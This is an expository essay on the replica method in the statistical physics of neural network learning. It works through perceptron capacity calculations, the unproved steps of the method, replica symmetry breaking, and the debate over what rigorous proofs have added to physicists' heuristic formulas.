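# How much mathematical rigor matters for statistical-physics theories of learning

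## What physicists calculate about learning, and which steps are unproved

The statistical physics of learning predicts how neural networks and other learning machines behave when they are very large. Statistical physics explains the properties of a magnet or a gas from the average behavior of its particles, without following any single particle. In the 1980s physicists began to apply its methods to networks. The weights of a network, the numbers that training adjusts, take the place of the particles, and the training examples act as a random but fixed environment. Physicists use these methods to calculate, for instance, how much data a network can memorize, or its error rate on new cases after a given number of examples.

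Many of the methods come from the study of spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the forces between atoms have random strengths and signs. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) dates their modern application to 1982, when John Hopfield described a memory made of N simple neurons and estimated that it could store about 0.14N random patterns. Elizabeth Gardner later asked how much a network could store with the best possible choice of weights. The field still builds on her approach, and *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024) reviews its extension to autoencoders and to attention, the core operation in language models.

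Most of these results began as heuristic calculations, which give a definite formula but contain steps nobody has justified mathematically. The main method is the replica method. Mathematicians have since proved many of the formulas, often by quite different arguments, and people disagree about what the proofs added. Some think they mostly confirmed what physicists already had good reason to trust. Others think they exposed hidden assumptions, corrected boundary cases and supplied tools that work on other problems. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing which steps are unproved, and a network with one neuron is enough to show them.

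### One neuron and random data

That network is the perceptron. It takes N input numbers ξ, multiplies each by a weight w, adds up the results and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum:

y = sign( (w₁ξ₁ + … + w_N ξ_N) / √N )

Only the direction of the weight vector matters, so physicists usually fix its length, which restricts it to a sphere. In a harder variant, the binary perceptron, each weight is either +1 or −1. The inputs of the P examples are random Gaussian numbers.

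Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, distinguishes two ways of labeling random inputs. In the storage problem, the labels are random and independent of the inputs, so there is no rule to learn and the question is whether any weights fit the data. The capacity is the largest ratio α = P/N of random examples to weights at which the network can still fit every example. In a teacher–student model, a known network (the teacher) labels the random inputs and a second network (the student) learns from those labels. The student has a rule to discover, so one can ask how often it errs on new inputs.

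When the student and teacher are both perceptrons, how often they disagree on new inputs depends only on their overlap R, the average product of their corresponding weights. They disagree on a fraction arccos(R)/π of inputs, which is half when R = 0 and about 14% when R = 0.9. Physicists call a quantity like R an order parameter, one of the few numbers that summarize a large system.

Physicists calculate in the high-dimensional limit, where the number of weights goes to infinity and the number of examples per weight, α, stays fixed. In this limit many quantities stop varying from one random data set to the next, and thresholds become sharp. One such threshold is the capacity, the value of α below which a random data set almost surely has a solution and above which it almost surely has none.

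### The replica calculation

In the storage problem, let Z be the fraction of the sphere whose weight vectors fit every example. Each new example cuts the sphere through its center and rules out one half. Any given weight vector matches a random label half the time, so the average of Z over data sets is E[Z] = 2^(−P). This average is misleading because a few data sets with unusually large Z dominate it. Since Z is roughly a product of many random factors, log Z is roughly a sum, and its average describes the typical data set. Physicists therefore try to calculate the average of (1/N) log Z.

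Averages of logarithms are hard to compute and averages of powers are easier, which is the reason for starting from

E[log Z] = lim (n → 0) of (1/n) log E[Zⁿ]

Montanari and Sen (2022), in *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists*, stress that this identity is exact at fixed system size, under mild conditions. (A data set with no solution has Z = 0 and an infinite logarithm, so a careful treatment first softens the constraints slightly.)

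For whole n, Zⁿ has a plain meaning: it is the chance that n weight vectors, drawn independently, all fit the same data. These n copies are the replicas. One can take every label to be +1, because the inputs are symmetric. For a single random input, the n sums that the copies compute are then Gaussian variables, and their covariances are the overlaps q_ab between copies a and b. So the chance that every copy gets the input right depends on the weights only through the overlaps. An integral over nN weights shrinks to an integral over n(n−1)/2 overlaps, which to leading order is

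E[Zⁿ] ≈ ∫ exp( N · [ ½ log det q + α log p(q) ] ) dq

The determinant term measures how common sets of n vectors with those overlaps are, and p(q) is the probability that n Gaussian variables with covariances q are all positive. When N is large, the largest value of the bracket dominates the integral. Finding that value is the saddle-point step, which is mathematically sound for each whole number n.

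The answer, however, sits near n = 0, and a matrix with a tenth of a row means nothing. Physicists get around this by assuming a form for the matrix. Replica symmetry is the assumption that all copies are alike, so that every pair has the same overlap q. The determinant then equals (1 − q)^(n−1) · (1 − q + nq), an ordinary expression in n. Dividing the bracket by n and letting n go to zero gives

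(1/N) E[log Z] → ½ [ log(1 − q) + q/(1 − q) ] + α ∫ log H( x √(q/(1 − q)) ) Dx

where Dx stands for averaging over a standard Gaussian x, and H(x) is the chance that such a variable exceeds x. The remaining unknown q takes the value at which the right-hand side is stationary, and it is the typical overlap between two solutions. Near q = 1 the leading part of the expression is (1 − α/2) / (2(1 − q)). As α grows, q climbs toward 1 and the solutions crowd together. They shrink to a point when the coefficient vanishes, at α = 2. That is the capacity, and it agrees with what Thomas Cover had proved in 1965 by a counting argument.

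So the calculation works here. Four of its moves nevertheless have no general justification:

- Exchanging the two limits. The true quantity sends n to zero at fixed N and only then lets N grow. The calculation lets N grow first, at each whole n. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, notes that nothing guarantees the same result in both orders.
- Continuing from whole numbers. A formula derived at n = 1, 2, 3 and so on stands in for the truth between 0 and 1, although infinitely many smooth functions pass through the same points.
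- Choosing the ansatz, the assumed form of the overlap matrix. Because the copies are interchangeable, a symmetric stationary point must exist. It need not be the relevant one.
- Choosing the saddle point. For whole n one maximizes, but near n = 0 the maximum often turns into a minimum. With no data at all (α = 0), two random vectors are almost perpendicular, so q should be 0, and q = 0 is indeed the minimum of the formula above. The number of pairs, n(n−1)/2, has become negative, which makes the flip understandable without proving anything.

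Montanari and Sen consider the substance of the replica method to be the formula that physicists construct for the growth of E[Zⁿ], not the identity for the logarithm. They describe it as an open problem to give the resulting n → 0 expression a mathematical meaning.

### Why the whole-number powers do not settle the answer

The continuation in n can go wrong even when one knows every whole-number moment exactly. Suppose u = log Z follows the standard normal distribution, with density φ(u). Then E[Zⁿ] = exp(n²/2), and the mean of log Z is 0. Now change the density to φ(u)(1 + ε sin 2πu), with ε between 0 and 1. The new density is never negative and still integrates to one, and it gives

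E[Zⁿ] = exp(n²/2) · [ 1 + ε · exp(−2π²) · sin(2πn) ]

The sine is zero at every whole n, so the whole-number moments of Z stay the same. The mean of log Z, which is the slope of this function at n = 0, changes from 0 to 2πε · exp(−2π²), about 1.7·10⁻⁸ε.

The example is standard enough that BME, the technical university in Budapest, sets a version of it as homework. *Validation of the Replica Trick for Simple Models* (Shinzato, 2016) makes the same point by adding D sin(2πn) to a polynomial in n. *Moment Problem in Replica Method* (Tanaka, 2007) gives similar counterexamples and concludes that the method has no unconditional justification.

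A shift of 10⁻⁸ is small, and it cannot occur in the perceptron, because Z there lies between 0 and 1 and the whole-number moments of a bounded variable determine its distribution. More generally, Carlson's theorem, a classical result about functions that agree at whole numbers, makes the continuation unique if the moments do not grow too fast. *On analyticity with respect to the replica number in random energy models* (2008) gives the limit on their growth as about e^(π|n|) per unit of system size.

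The more serious problem comes from the large-N limit. A replica calculation uses only the exponential growth rates of the moments, and Montanari and Sen point out that the rates at whole n do not fix the typical value of log Z. For example, suppose Z equals 1 with probability e^(−N/2) and e^(−N) otherwise. For every whole n from 1 up, the rare value dominates E[Zⁿ], so the growth rate is −½, while the typical value of (1/N) log Z is −1. If e^(−N) is replaced by e^(−2N), the typical value drops to −2, but the growth rates at these n stay at −½. The growth rate has a kink between n = 0 and n = 1, because the typical value of Z dominates E[Zⁿ] below that point and the rare value dominates above it. The rates at whole n do not show where the kink is.

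Kinks like this occur in models that physicists care about. Parisi (2009), in *The mean field theory of spin glasses*, explains that at low temperature the infinite-size function of n is not analytic, although every finite-size version is, so plain continuation from whole numbers fails. *Exact Analytic Continuation with Respect to the Replica Number* solves a discrete random energy model, a simplified spin glass, and finds a transition at a replica number between 0 and 1 when the temperature is low enough. Uniqueness at finite size doesn't help there, because the calculation takes N to infinity before it continues in n. Shinzato's positive results are consistent with this, since they come from several simple models with no large-N limit, where continuation from whole numbers gave the right function. They support the continuation itself but don't test the exchange of limits.

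### When the copies are not alike

A wrong ansatz sometimes produces an impossible result. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, introduced in 1975, has N spins, each +1 or −1, with a random coupling between every pair. Assuming replica symmetry gives an entropy at zero temperature of −1/(2π), or about −0.16, per spin. Entropy here is the logarithm of a number of configurations, so it cannot be negative. The replica-symmetric formula for the binary perceptron also gives a negative entropy, meaning fewer than one solution, when α exceeds about 0.833. Physicists therefore place the capacity at that value, where the entropy reaches zero.

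In 1979, Giorgio Parisi proposed replica symmetry breaking as a remedy. In its one-step form, the copies fall into groups, with one overlap for pairs in the same group and a smaller one for pairs in different groups. Dividing the groups again gives more levels, and in the limit of infinitely many levels, a function q(x) on the interval from 0 to 1 replaces the single number q. *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (2023) explains the physical meaning in terms of the overlap between two configurations drawn independently from the same system. If the system can settle into many distinct states, the overlap depends on whether both configurations came from the same state, so it takes a range of values even in an infinite system.

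The shape of the solution set helps physicists guess which ansatz is correct. The solutions of the spherical perceptron form one convex region, and Malatesta reports that replica symmetry is correct in this case. Allowing small violations of the constraints (a negative margin) makes the region non-convex. The symmetric formula then gives only an upper bound on the capacity, and finding the correct value should require the full hierarchy.

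The construction uses matrices with zero rows and zero columns, and one version begins with a prime number p and later lets p take values below 1. Parisi wrote that "there are no serious mathematical justifications for this procedure". The procedure's formula for the free energy of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model was nonetheless correct, as Francesco Guerra and Michel Talagrand later proved by other methods.

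Scardecchia lists three ways to check a calculation that has not been proved: test whether the chosen saddle point is stable when the overlaps depart slightly from the assumed form, look for violations of physical constraints such as a negative entropy, and compare the results with simulations. None of these is conclusive. In the binary perceptron, for example, the replica-symmetric solution passes the stability test but is still wrong, and its negative entropy revealed the error.

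### The cavity method and approximate message passing

The cavity method arrives at the same formulas without any continuation in n. One adds a single variable to a large system and calculates the force the others exert on it, using their state before it was added. The earlier state is used because the other variables react to the new one, and their reaction must not count as independent information about it. If the old variables are only weakly correlated, the force is Gaussian, with a mean and variance that depend on the order parameters. Requiring the new variable to be statistically like the old ones then gives equations for those parameters. Weak correlation is the unproved step, and it takes the place of the replica-symmetry assumption in the other derivation. But it is an ordinary statement about probabilities, which mathematicians can try to prove, and Parisi credits this probabilistic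 version with inspiring the rigorous results.

Approximate message passing turns similar reasoning into an algorithm. It repeatedly multiplies its current estimates by the data matrix, applies a simple function to each entry and subtracts a correction that cancels feedback from earlier estimates. The correction makes the function's input behave like the true values plus Gaussian noise. A short recursion called state evolution predicts the noise, and hence the error, at each step. For noisy linear measurements of an unknown vector, with δ measurements per unknown, the noise variance at the next step equals the measurement noise variance plus 1/δ times the current mean squared error. This prediction has been proved for suitable random data in the high-dimensional limit. Gabrié and colleagues note that the fixed points of state evolution correspond to the stationary points of the replica-symmetric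 formula. Researchers have used the algorithm to prove replica results in convex models.

### Grades of support

Some formulas are derived heuristically and never proved. Researchers can still test them in simulation by solving many random instances of moderate size and comparing the results with the formula. This checks every step of the derivation at once and can catch a badly wrong ansatz, but noise and the limited size of the instances make the comparison too imprecise to detect an error as small as the one in the sine example.

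A conditional theorem is a valid proof from a stated condition that nobody has proved. *Statistical Mechanics of MAP Estimation* (2016), for instance, states the continuation in n and the exchange of limits as a formal assumption and derives its results from it, so the reader knows exactly what to doubt. A computer-assisted proof has no unproved condition but relies on a computer for part of the work, such as bounding an integral with guaranteed control of rounding errors. In a full proof, every step follows from accepted mathematics without such numerical help. Cover's result on the spherical perceptron is one example. Gabrié and colleagues report another, which covers the entire replica-symmetric picture for the teacher–student perceptron in the Bayes-optimal case, where the student knows the probability distribution behind the teacher's weights and labels.

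These grades do not strictly rank how much trust a result deserves. A conditional theorem gives no support to its conclusion if its condition turns out to be false, and a formula that has matched simulations across many settings may deserve a good deal of trust even without a proof.

### Three gaps between a formula and a network

A heuristic calculation gives a formula for a model's behavior in the limit, but the true behavior may differ from that formula. This possible difference is the derivation gap. A proof of the formula closes the derivation gap but no others.

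The finite-size gap is the difference between the infinite-size formula and the behavior of a system of actual size. For the spherical perceptron, Cover's count gives this gap exactly. With N = 100 weights, a random data set has a solution with probability of about 93% at α = 1.8, exactly 50% at α = 2 and about 9% at α = 2.2. The probability therefore falls gradually around the threshold, and a theorem about the infinite-size limit does not by itself give the width of that fall.

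The modelling gap is the difference between a real network and the simplified model that theorists analyze. Real data, such as photographs and sentences, are not independent Gaussian numbers. To bring their models closer to practice, theorists often assume Gaussian equivalence, which means that Gaussian features with the same means and covariances can replace complicated ones without changing the errors. The models' architectures are also limited. Those in Cui's review have a fixed number of hidden units while the input dimension grows, and Gabrié and colleagues call deeper networks whose layers all widen in proportion a major challenge for the whole approach. *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* identifies structured data as the problem that the theory of deep networks still has to solve. Physicists lack both an agreed model and a proof for that problem.

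## The case that proofs mostly confirm what physicists already knew

The physicist Lenka Zdeborová said in her 2023 Paris talk *When proofs inspire physics* that some of her colleagues look down on proofs of results "that they have known for a long time". She gave the talk to argue against this attitude, but there is a reasonable argument for it. A replica calculation gives definite numbers, which people can test in simulations and use in further work. If a formula has held up through thirty years of such use, proving it makes it a theorem but doesn't change the numbers.

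People who write the proofs often describe them as confirming what physicists had already found. Several of these proofs concern generalized linear models, such as the perceptron, whose output is some chosen function of a single weighted sum of the inputs. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, call the early replica results on learning in the perceptron "non-rigorous, yet correct". Gerbelot, Abbara and Krzakala (2020), in *Asymptotic Errors for Teacher-Student Convex Generalized Linear Models*, proved without changes a formula that Yoshiyuki Kabashima had conjectured in 2008. Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, report that their theorem agrees exactly with the physicists' conjectures, including the conditions under which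 the formula holds.

### The record

Other proofs also confirmed results that physicists had already derived. Guerra and Talagrand proved Parisi's spin-glass formula, and Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula for the spherical perceptron. Zdeborová (2021), in *Understanding Machine Learning via Exactly Solvable Statistical Physics Models*, gives another example, the committee machine, which is a two-layer network with a small, fixed number of hidden units. Schwarze solved it with the replica method in 1992, and Aubin and colleagues proved the solution correct in 2018.

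| Prediction | Year | Proof | Year | Did the formula change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass (Parisi) | 1979–80 | Guerra (one-sided bound), Talagrand (equality) | 2003, 2006 | No |
| Capacity of the spherical perceptron (Gardner) | 1987–88 | Shcherbina and Tirozzi | 2003 | No |
| Jump to perfect generalization in the binary teacher–student perceptron | 1989–90 | Barbier and colleagues | posted 2017, published 2019 | No, though published values of the threshold differ slightly |
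| Best achievable error in the committee machine (Schwarze) | 1992 | Aubin and colleagues | 2018 | No; the proof needs a technical assumption |
| Errors of convex generalized linear models (Kabashima) | 2008 | Gerbelot and colleagues | 2020 | No; the proof assumes that the formula's equations have exactly one solution |
| Errors of non-convex generalized linear models, where replica symmetry is stable | no single date; the stability condition is from 1978 | Vilucchio and colleagues | 2025 | No |

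Parisi's formula is the most impressive example, because its derivation looked the least trustworthy: it relied on a matrix with zero rows. Using methods that avoid this step, Guerra showed that the true free energy is never below Parisi's value, and three years later Talagrand showed that the two are equal.

Gardner's formula is easier to write down. She required the perceptron's weighted sum to have the right sign and also to clear zero by a margin κ. Replica symmetry then gives a capacity of

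α(κ) = 1 / ∫ (t + κ)² Dt, with t running from −κ to infinity.

At κ = 0 the integral is one half and the capacity is 2, as Cover had already proved. Cover's counting argument does not extend to positive margins, so the formula's predictions there were new. For example, a margin of 1 lowers the capacity to about 0.52. Shcherbina and Tirozzi confirmed the formula for all κ ≥ 0.

The binary teacher–student perceptron shows what a proof of this kind settles and what it leaves to numerical work. The teacher's weights are all +1 or −1, and the student knows this. Each new example rules out some of the 2^N candidate weight vectors. The replica calculation gives the entropy s, the logarithm of the number of surviving candidates divided by N:

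s = log 2 − r(1 + q)/2 + ∫ log cosh(r + z√r) Dz − α · h(q)

Here q is the overlap between the teacher and a typical surviving candidate, r is an auxiliary unknown, and h(q) is the student's average remaining uncertainty about the label of a new input. q and r take values at which s is stationary. The entropy s starts at log 2 and falls as examples arrive. Near the threshold, q is about 0.70 and r is about 1.58. The terms without α then add up to 0.4858 and h(q) is 0.3903, so s reaches zero at α ≈ 1.245. At that point, the error rate of a typical candidate on new inputs drops from about a quarter to zero, because essentially only the teacher's own weights are left.

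Barbier and colleagues proved the formula for the best achievable error, and with it the jump, but they give the threshold as 1.249. Zdeborová gives 1.245, which matches the value calculated from the formula above. The difference has no theoretical importance. It arose because the theorem doesn't cover the decimal value, which was computed by numerical integration without rigorous error bounds, as Barbier and colleagues say.

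Physicists also had a value for the storage capacity of the binary perceptron, about 0.833, decades before mathematicians could prove it.

### What the 2025 proof covers

Convexity made many of the earlier proofs possible. When a training objective is convex, every local minimum is global, and mathematicians have strong tools for such problems. The replica calculation requires replica symmetry rather than convexity, so physicists expected the same kind of formula to hold for many non-convex objectives too.

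Vilucchio and colleagues studied models trained on Gaussian inputs, with labels that depend on a teacher's weighted sum of those inputs. Training minimizes a loss plus a penalty on the weights, either of which may be non-convex. They proved that, as the number of weights and examples grows, the minimum of this objective converges to the solution of a problem with six scalar unknowns. The same six numbers give the distance between the learned weights and the teacher's.

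The proof traps the answer between two bounds. A comparison theorem for Gaussian processes, due to Yehoram Gordon, shows that the minimum cannot lie below the formula's value. For the other direction, Vilucchio and colleagues build an approximate message passing algorithm that reaches this value. The algorithm converges if

α · E[f′²] · E[g′²] < 1,

where f and g are the two functions it applies to its estimates in each round. The left-hand side is the factor by which a small disturbance grows or shrinks from one round to the next. Physicists had derived the same inequality, the replicon condition, by asking whether the replica-symmetric saddle point is stable. They had therefore predicted both the formula and the region where it holds.

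The theorem covers only single-layer models with Gaussian inputs, and besides the replicon condition, it requires some regularity in the loss and the penalty. It describes the global minimum, which gradient descent may not find. Where the replicon condition fails, the replica-symmetric formula is wrong, and the correct answer requires replica symmetry breaking, which Vilucchio and colleagues do not analyze. The theorem still has practical uses, including a proof that Tukey's loss, which is non-convex and caps the influence of extreme errors, beats the more common Huber loss on data contaminated with outliers.

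### The checks that stand in for proof

Whether physicists "already knew" a result depends on how they could have known it. Their main checks are simulation, the stability of the saddle point and the sign of the entropy. All three apply to the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, whose first replica solution was wrong.

With couplings of variance 1/N, that replica-symmetric solution gives an entropy per spin at temperature T of

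s = −¼ · [(1 − q)/T]² + ∫ S₁(z√q / T) Dz

where S₁(x) = log(2 cosh x) − x tanh x is the entropy of a single spin in a field x. The second term is never negative, and it vanishes as T goes to zero because almost every spin then freezes in the direction of its field. The first term does not vanish. The overlap satisfies 1 − q = ∫ sech²(z√q / T) Dz, and at low temperature only values of z close to zero contribute to this integral, which makes it approximately T√(2/π). So (1 − q)/T tends to √(2/π), and the entropy tends to −(2/π)/4 = −1/(2π), the impossible value of about −0.16. One can therefore see that the formula is wrong at low temperature without knowing the right answer.

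Sherrington and Kirkpatrick noticed the problem themselves. According to *Low energy excitations of vector spin glasses* (2023), they also found that their simulations disagreed with the theory in the same temperature range. The formula gives a lowest energy of −√(2/π), or about −0.798 per spin. The true value is about −0.763, and simulations can detect a difference that large.

Physicists then used the entropy to help measure progress toward the right solution. *The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass model in the presence of a random field* (2014) reports that one step of replica symmetry breaking raises the zero-temperature entropy from about −0.16 to about −0.01, which is still impossible but much closer to zero. With Parisi's full hierarchy, the entropy is never negative and reaches zero only at zero temperature. *The Renormalization Group for Disordered Systems* (2013) reports that even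 the first, approximate version agreed well with simulations, while the replica-symmetric solution clearly did not. Physicists now routinely infer from the negative entropy that replica symmetry must break. *TASI lectures on complex structures* (2011), from a summer school, draws this conclusion directly.

This example supports the view that physics corrects itself, because physicists found the error, repaired it and had the right formula more than twenty years before the proof. But the negative entropy only showed that something was wrong. *The Renormalization Group for Disordered Systems* recounts that some people first blamed the mathematically doubtful parts of the replica method, when the actual cause was the assumption of replica symmetry.

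The stability check is more specific, because it tests the assumed pattern of overlaps directly. In 1978 Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless worked out the condition for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, which without an external field is

(1/T²) · ∫ sech⁴(z√q / T) Dz ≤ 1.

The solution fails the stability check at every temperature below the spin-glass transition at T = 1, but its entropy becomes negative only at lower temperatures, so the stability check is more sensitive here. In the binary perceptron's storage problem, only the entropy check revealed the error, so both checks are needed.

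The entropy check is also less useful when variables are continuous, because entropy then measures the logarithm of a volume, which can be negative without any error. *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game* studies a model of agents who each try to be in the minority. The model's variables range continuously from −1 to +1, so a negative entropy would not ordinarily indicate an error. In one version of the game, however, the minima sit at the corners, where every variable is exactly −1 or +1, and a negative entropy there does indicate an error. Most neural networks have continuous weights, so physicists rely mainly on stability and simulation to check results about them.

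### Calculating where no proof reaches

If proofs mostly confirm what physicists already knew, waiting for them delays work on problems that heuristic calculation can reach and proofs can't yet handle. In *Why physics is unreasonably good at creating new math*, an article from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers observes that physicists worry much less about rigorous proof than mathematicians do, which can let them explore mathematical territory faster.

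Zdeborová's *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* (2020) applied the argument to neural networks. She wrote that learning theorists hold themselves to very high standards of rigor, while engineers mostly try to lower the test error. She saw room between them for work that is principled "but not necessarily fully mathematically rigorous", and compared this approach to how physicists developed quantum mechanics.

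The calculation in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, October 2025) is a good test of how far this approach can go. It considers a student network with one or more hidden layers that learns from a teacher of the same architecture. The width of every layer grows in proportion to the number of inputs d, and the number of examples grows like d², so there are about as many examples as weights. Earlier theories avoided this combination by assuming only a few hidden units, layers so wide that the hidden weights barely move during training, neurons without any nonlinearity, or far fewer examples. In 2021 Zdeborová listed a closely related problem, with many outputs instead of one, as lacking even a heuristic formula.

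Barbier and colleagues calculate the lowest error that any learning method could achieve from a given amount of data, along with order parameters that show which parts of the teacher an optimal student has recovered. With little data, a student with one hidden layer learns at most a quadratic approximation of the teacher's function, and its hidden units do not match the teacher's. Past a threshold amount of data, they begin to align with individual units of the teacher, first with those that influence the output most. In networks with two hidden layers, the first layer aligns before the second. Deeper teachers require more data per layer.

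Several steps of the derivation have no proof. The main one is the assumption that the teacher and several independently sampled students give jointly Gaussian outputs for the same new input. Barbier and colleagues say they cannot prove this. They also drop some overlaps between different hidden units as negligible. For some activation functions they replace a complicated distribution over matrices with a simpler one that has the same second moment.

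The formulas do not cover every activation function either. They allow almost any function in networks with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, they cover functions such as the hyperbolic tangent but not ReLU, which is common in practice. With three or more, they require unusual functions, such as a hyperbolic tangent with its linear part removed. Barbier and colleagues attribute these restrictions to the growing number of order parameters, not to a limit of the method.

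A direct test of the theory's Gaussian assumption, in networks with 300 inputs, compared a statistic of the joint distribution of outputs with its predicted value and found an average discrepancy of 1.5%. In experiments with Monte Carlo samplers, which draw weights from the distribution the theory describes, the measured errors and overlaps closely followed the predicted curves. Most of these experiments used networks with 150 to 200 inputs. The formulas also predicted where the samplers and ADAM, a standard training algorithm, would get stuck on the way to the best solution, exactly in some cases and approximately in others. For inputs taken from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the predictions were accurate except when there were few examples. The labels in that test still came from a random teacher network, so only the inputs were realistic.

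Two features weaken these tests somewhat. To check the predicted optimum, Barbier and colleagues often started the sampler at the teacher's own weights, because reaching it from a random start could take time exponential in d. A match therefore shows that the predicted solution exists and has the predicted error, but it is weaker evidence that no other solution is as good or better. For three hidden layers, they could test only networks with 50 inputs, or 30 for two of the points, and finite-size effects may be large at those sizes.

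For a single hidden layer with Gaussian weights and a quadratic activation, the theory can be compared with a theorem. By that theorem, the student never aligns with the teacher's individual units, but the replica equations seem to predict that it does when there are fewer hidden units than inputs. Barbier and colleagues report this mismatch themselves. It may be a numerical error, because the two free entropies differ by at most about 1% and the integrals are hard to evaluate there. They say they can neither confirm nor rule out that the theory is exact in cases that involve these matrix integrals, despite the excellent match with simulations. They are more confident about the cases without such integrals, including the deepest networks, and for one hidden layer they have a partial proof in a special case.

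### How formulas get into the table

The table has six entries and no failures, but the way formulas get into such a table makes it unsafe to infer that an unproved replica formula is almost certainly right.

Proving one of these results can take years, so mathematicians prefer to work on statements they believe. Suppose physicists have 100 formulas, of which 80 are correct, and mathematicians choose the 30 that look safest, of which 29 are correct. They eventually prove the 29. The attempt to prove the thirtieth might produce a counterexample, but it might also stall, and stalled proofs rarely get published. A list of proved formulas would leave out the false one either way. If the attempt stalls, the published record contains 29 confirmations and no corrections, even though only 51 of the 70 formulas nobody tried to prove, or 73%, are correct.

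Six cases would be too few even without this selection. Six successes in six independent, randomly chosen cases would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 61%. These cases are not independent, since five of the six rely on replica symmetry and several of the proofs share methods and authors.

The table also depends on which prediction one counts. Its first row uses Parisi's formula of 1979–80, but the first replica answer for that model, published by Sherrington and Kirkpatrick in 1975, was wrong at low temperature. A table of first published answers would list that formula as changed. Defenders can fairly object that physicists corrected the error themselves. But then the record supports formulas that have been through a long period of criticism, not one published last year.

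Physicists have a good reply to the selection argument. Mathematicians trusted these formulas because they had passed the usual simulation, stability and entropy checks, and many unproved formulas have passed the same checks. The relevant error rate is therefore the one for formulas that pass these checks, and selection distorts it much less than it distorts the error rate for replica calculations in general.

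Some theorems also cover far more cases than people had checked in advance. The 2017 result of Barbier and colleagues applies, under technical conditions, to every activation function and every distribution of the teacher's weights in its class. Physicists had worked through many of these cases individually, but certainly not all, and the general formula held for the rest too. *Strong replica symmetry in high-dimensional optimal Bayesian inference* (2020) goes further in one respect by treating Bayes-optimal problems in general. It derives replica symmetry from a standard assumption about the free energy, after slightly modifying the problem. It cites proofs of replica formulas for estimating matrices, tensors and the unknowns in random linear systems. These problems share a structure that makes replica symmetry hold, and nobody picked them individually for having answers that looked safe.

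This reply is convincing for problems with that structure, and for convex or replicon-stable problems like those in the table. A new replica-symmetric formula for such a problem deserves a lot of confidence once it has passed the usual checks, even before anyone proves it. The reply is less convincing when a calculation adds new kinds of steps. The multilayer theory of 2025 is Bayes-optimal, so the record supports its use of replica symmetry. But the record provides little evidence about whether the Gaussian assumption holds at this amount of data, or whether one matrix distribution can replace another. The evidence for those steps comes from simulations, which could miss a 1% discrepancy in the free entropy like the one in the quadratic case.

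## The case that proofs add understanding and reusable tools

In her 2023 talk, Zdeborová argued that proofs about disordered systems and statistical inference had "provided understanding and insights that were eluding researchers in physics". If she is right, much of what the proofs contributed goes beyond confirming or correcting formulas. A proof that leaves a formula unchanged can still explain why it holds, or introduce a method that solves other problems.

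Chatterjee (2026), in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, credits Talagrand with helping to turn detailed physical predictions into "a durable mathematical theory", with methods of proof that others could reuse. Talagrand was more modest in *Abel interview 2024*, where he told Dundas and Skau that he wouldn't call his proof of Parisi's formula an important result. He said that it needed only "old mathematics" and that every physicist was already convinced the formula was right. He was pleased that Parisi said in a lecture soon afterwards, "Now we are sure that the solution is correct."

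Taken alone, Talagrand's theorem fits the view that proofs mostly confirm existing results. The case that proofs also add understanding and reusable tools depends on the methods behind such theorems and how people have since used those methods.

### Interpolation

Interpolation connects a hard model to an easy one by a continuous path and controls what changes along the way. For the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the easy model has no couplings between spins, and each spin feels only its own random field, with variance q. At a point t on the path, between 0 and 1, one multiplies the couplings by √t and the fields by √(1 − t). Let φ(t) be the average of (1/N) log Z at that point, and let β be one divided by the temperature. The spins are independent at t = 0, so φ(0) is easy to compute:

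φ(0) = log 2 + ∫ log cosh(βz√q) Dz

The unknown quantity is φ(1). Because the couplings and fields are Gaussian, integration by parts gives the slope of φ, up to a term that vanishes as N grows:

φ′(t) = (β²/4) · [ (1 − q)² − ⟨(R − q)²⟩ ]

Here R is the overlap between two configurations drawn independently from the system at t, and the angle brackets average over those draws and over the randomness of the model. The last term is the average of a square, so leaving it out can only make the slope larger. Adding up the slope from 0 to 1 then gives, for large N and every choice of q,

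(1/N) E[log Z] ≤ log 2 + ∫ log cosh(βz√q) Dz + (β²/4)(1 − q)²

The right-hand side is the replica-symmetric formula. The free energy is −T log Z, so an upper bound here is a lower bound on the free energy. The derivation needs no copies and no limit of n going to zero. It also gives the formula's error, which is β²/4 times the average squared distance between R and q along the path. The formula is therefore exact only if the overlap settles on the single value q. Physicists had already associated replica symmetry with a single overlap, and the derivation expresses that connection as an identity.

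In *Broken Replica Symmetry Bounds in the Mean Field Spin Glass Model*, Guerra replaced the simple random fields with a hierarchy of them, arranged like Parisi's groups within groups. The same argument about signs then gives Parisi's formula as a bound. Guerra and Fabio Toninelli had also used interpolation to prove that (1/N) E[log Z] converges as N grows, which the replica calculation assumes. Talagrand needed the opposite bound. After about eight years of work, he noticed that he could get it from an upper bound on two coupled copies of the system, which a small variation of Guerra's method could supply.

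Rigorous work also explained the hierarchy, which Parisi had assumed in his calculation. Suppose one draws s configurations from the same system and then one more. In 1998 Stefano Ghirlanda and Guerra found identities that constrain the new configuration's overlap with the first one. With probability 1/s this overlap behaves like a fresh value, and otherwise it equals one of the s − 1 overlaps between the first configuration and the others. Chatterjee explains that a random change to the energy, too small to affect the limiting free energy, is enough to enforce these identities. Dmitry Panchenko later proved that they imply ultrametricity, which means that the two smallest overlaps among any three configurations are equal, as they are when configurations form groups within groups.

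Interpolation works on other models if they have Gaussian randomness, a solvable reference model and a way to control the overlap term in the slope. Talagrand's 2003 book already covered the perceptron and Hopfield's memory model as well as spin glasses. In Bayes-optimal problems, the true weights are statistically interchangeable with weights sampled by the student, and this symmetry helps keep the overlap from fluctuating.

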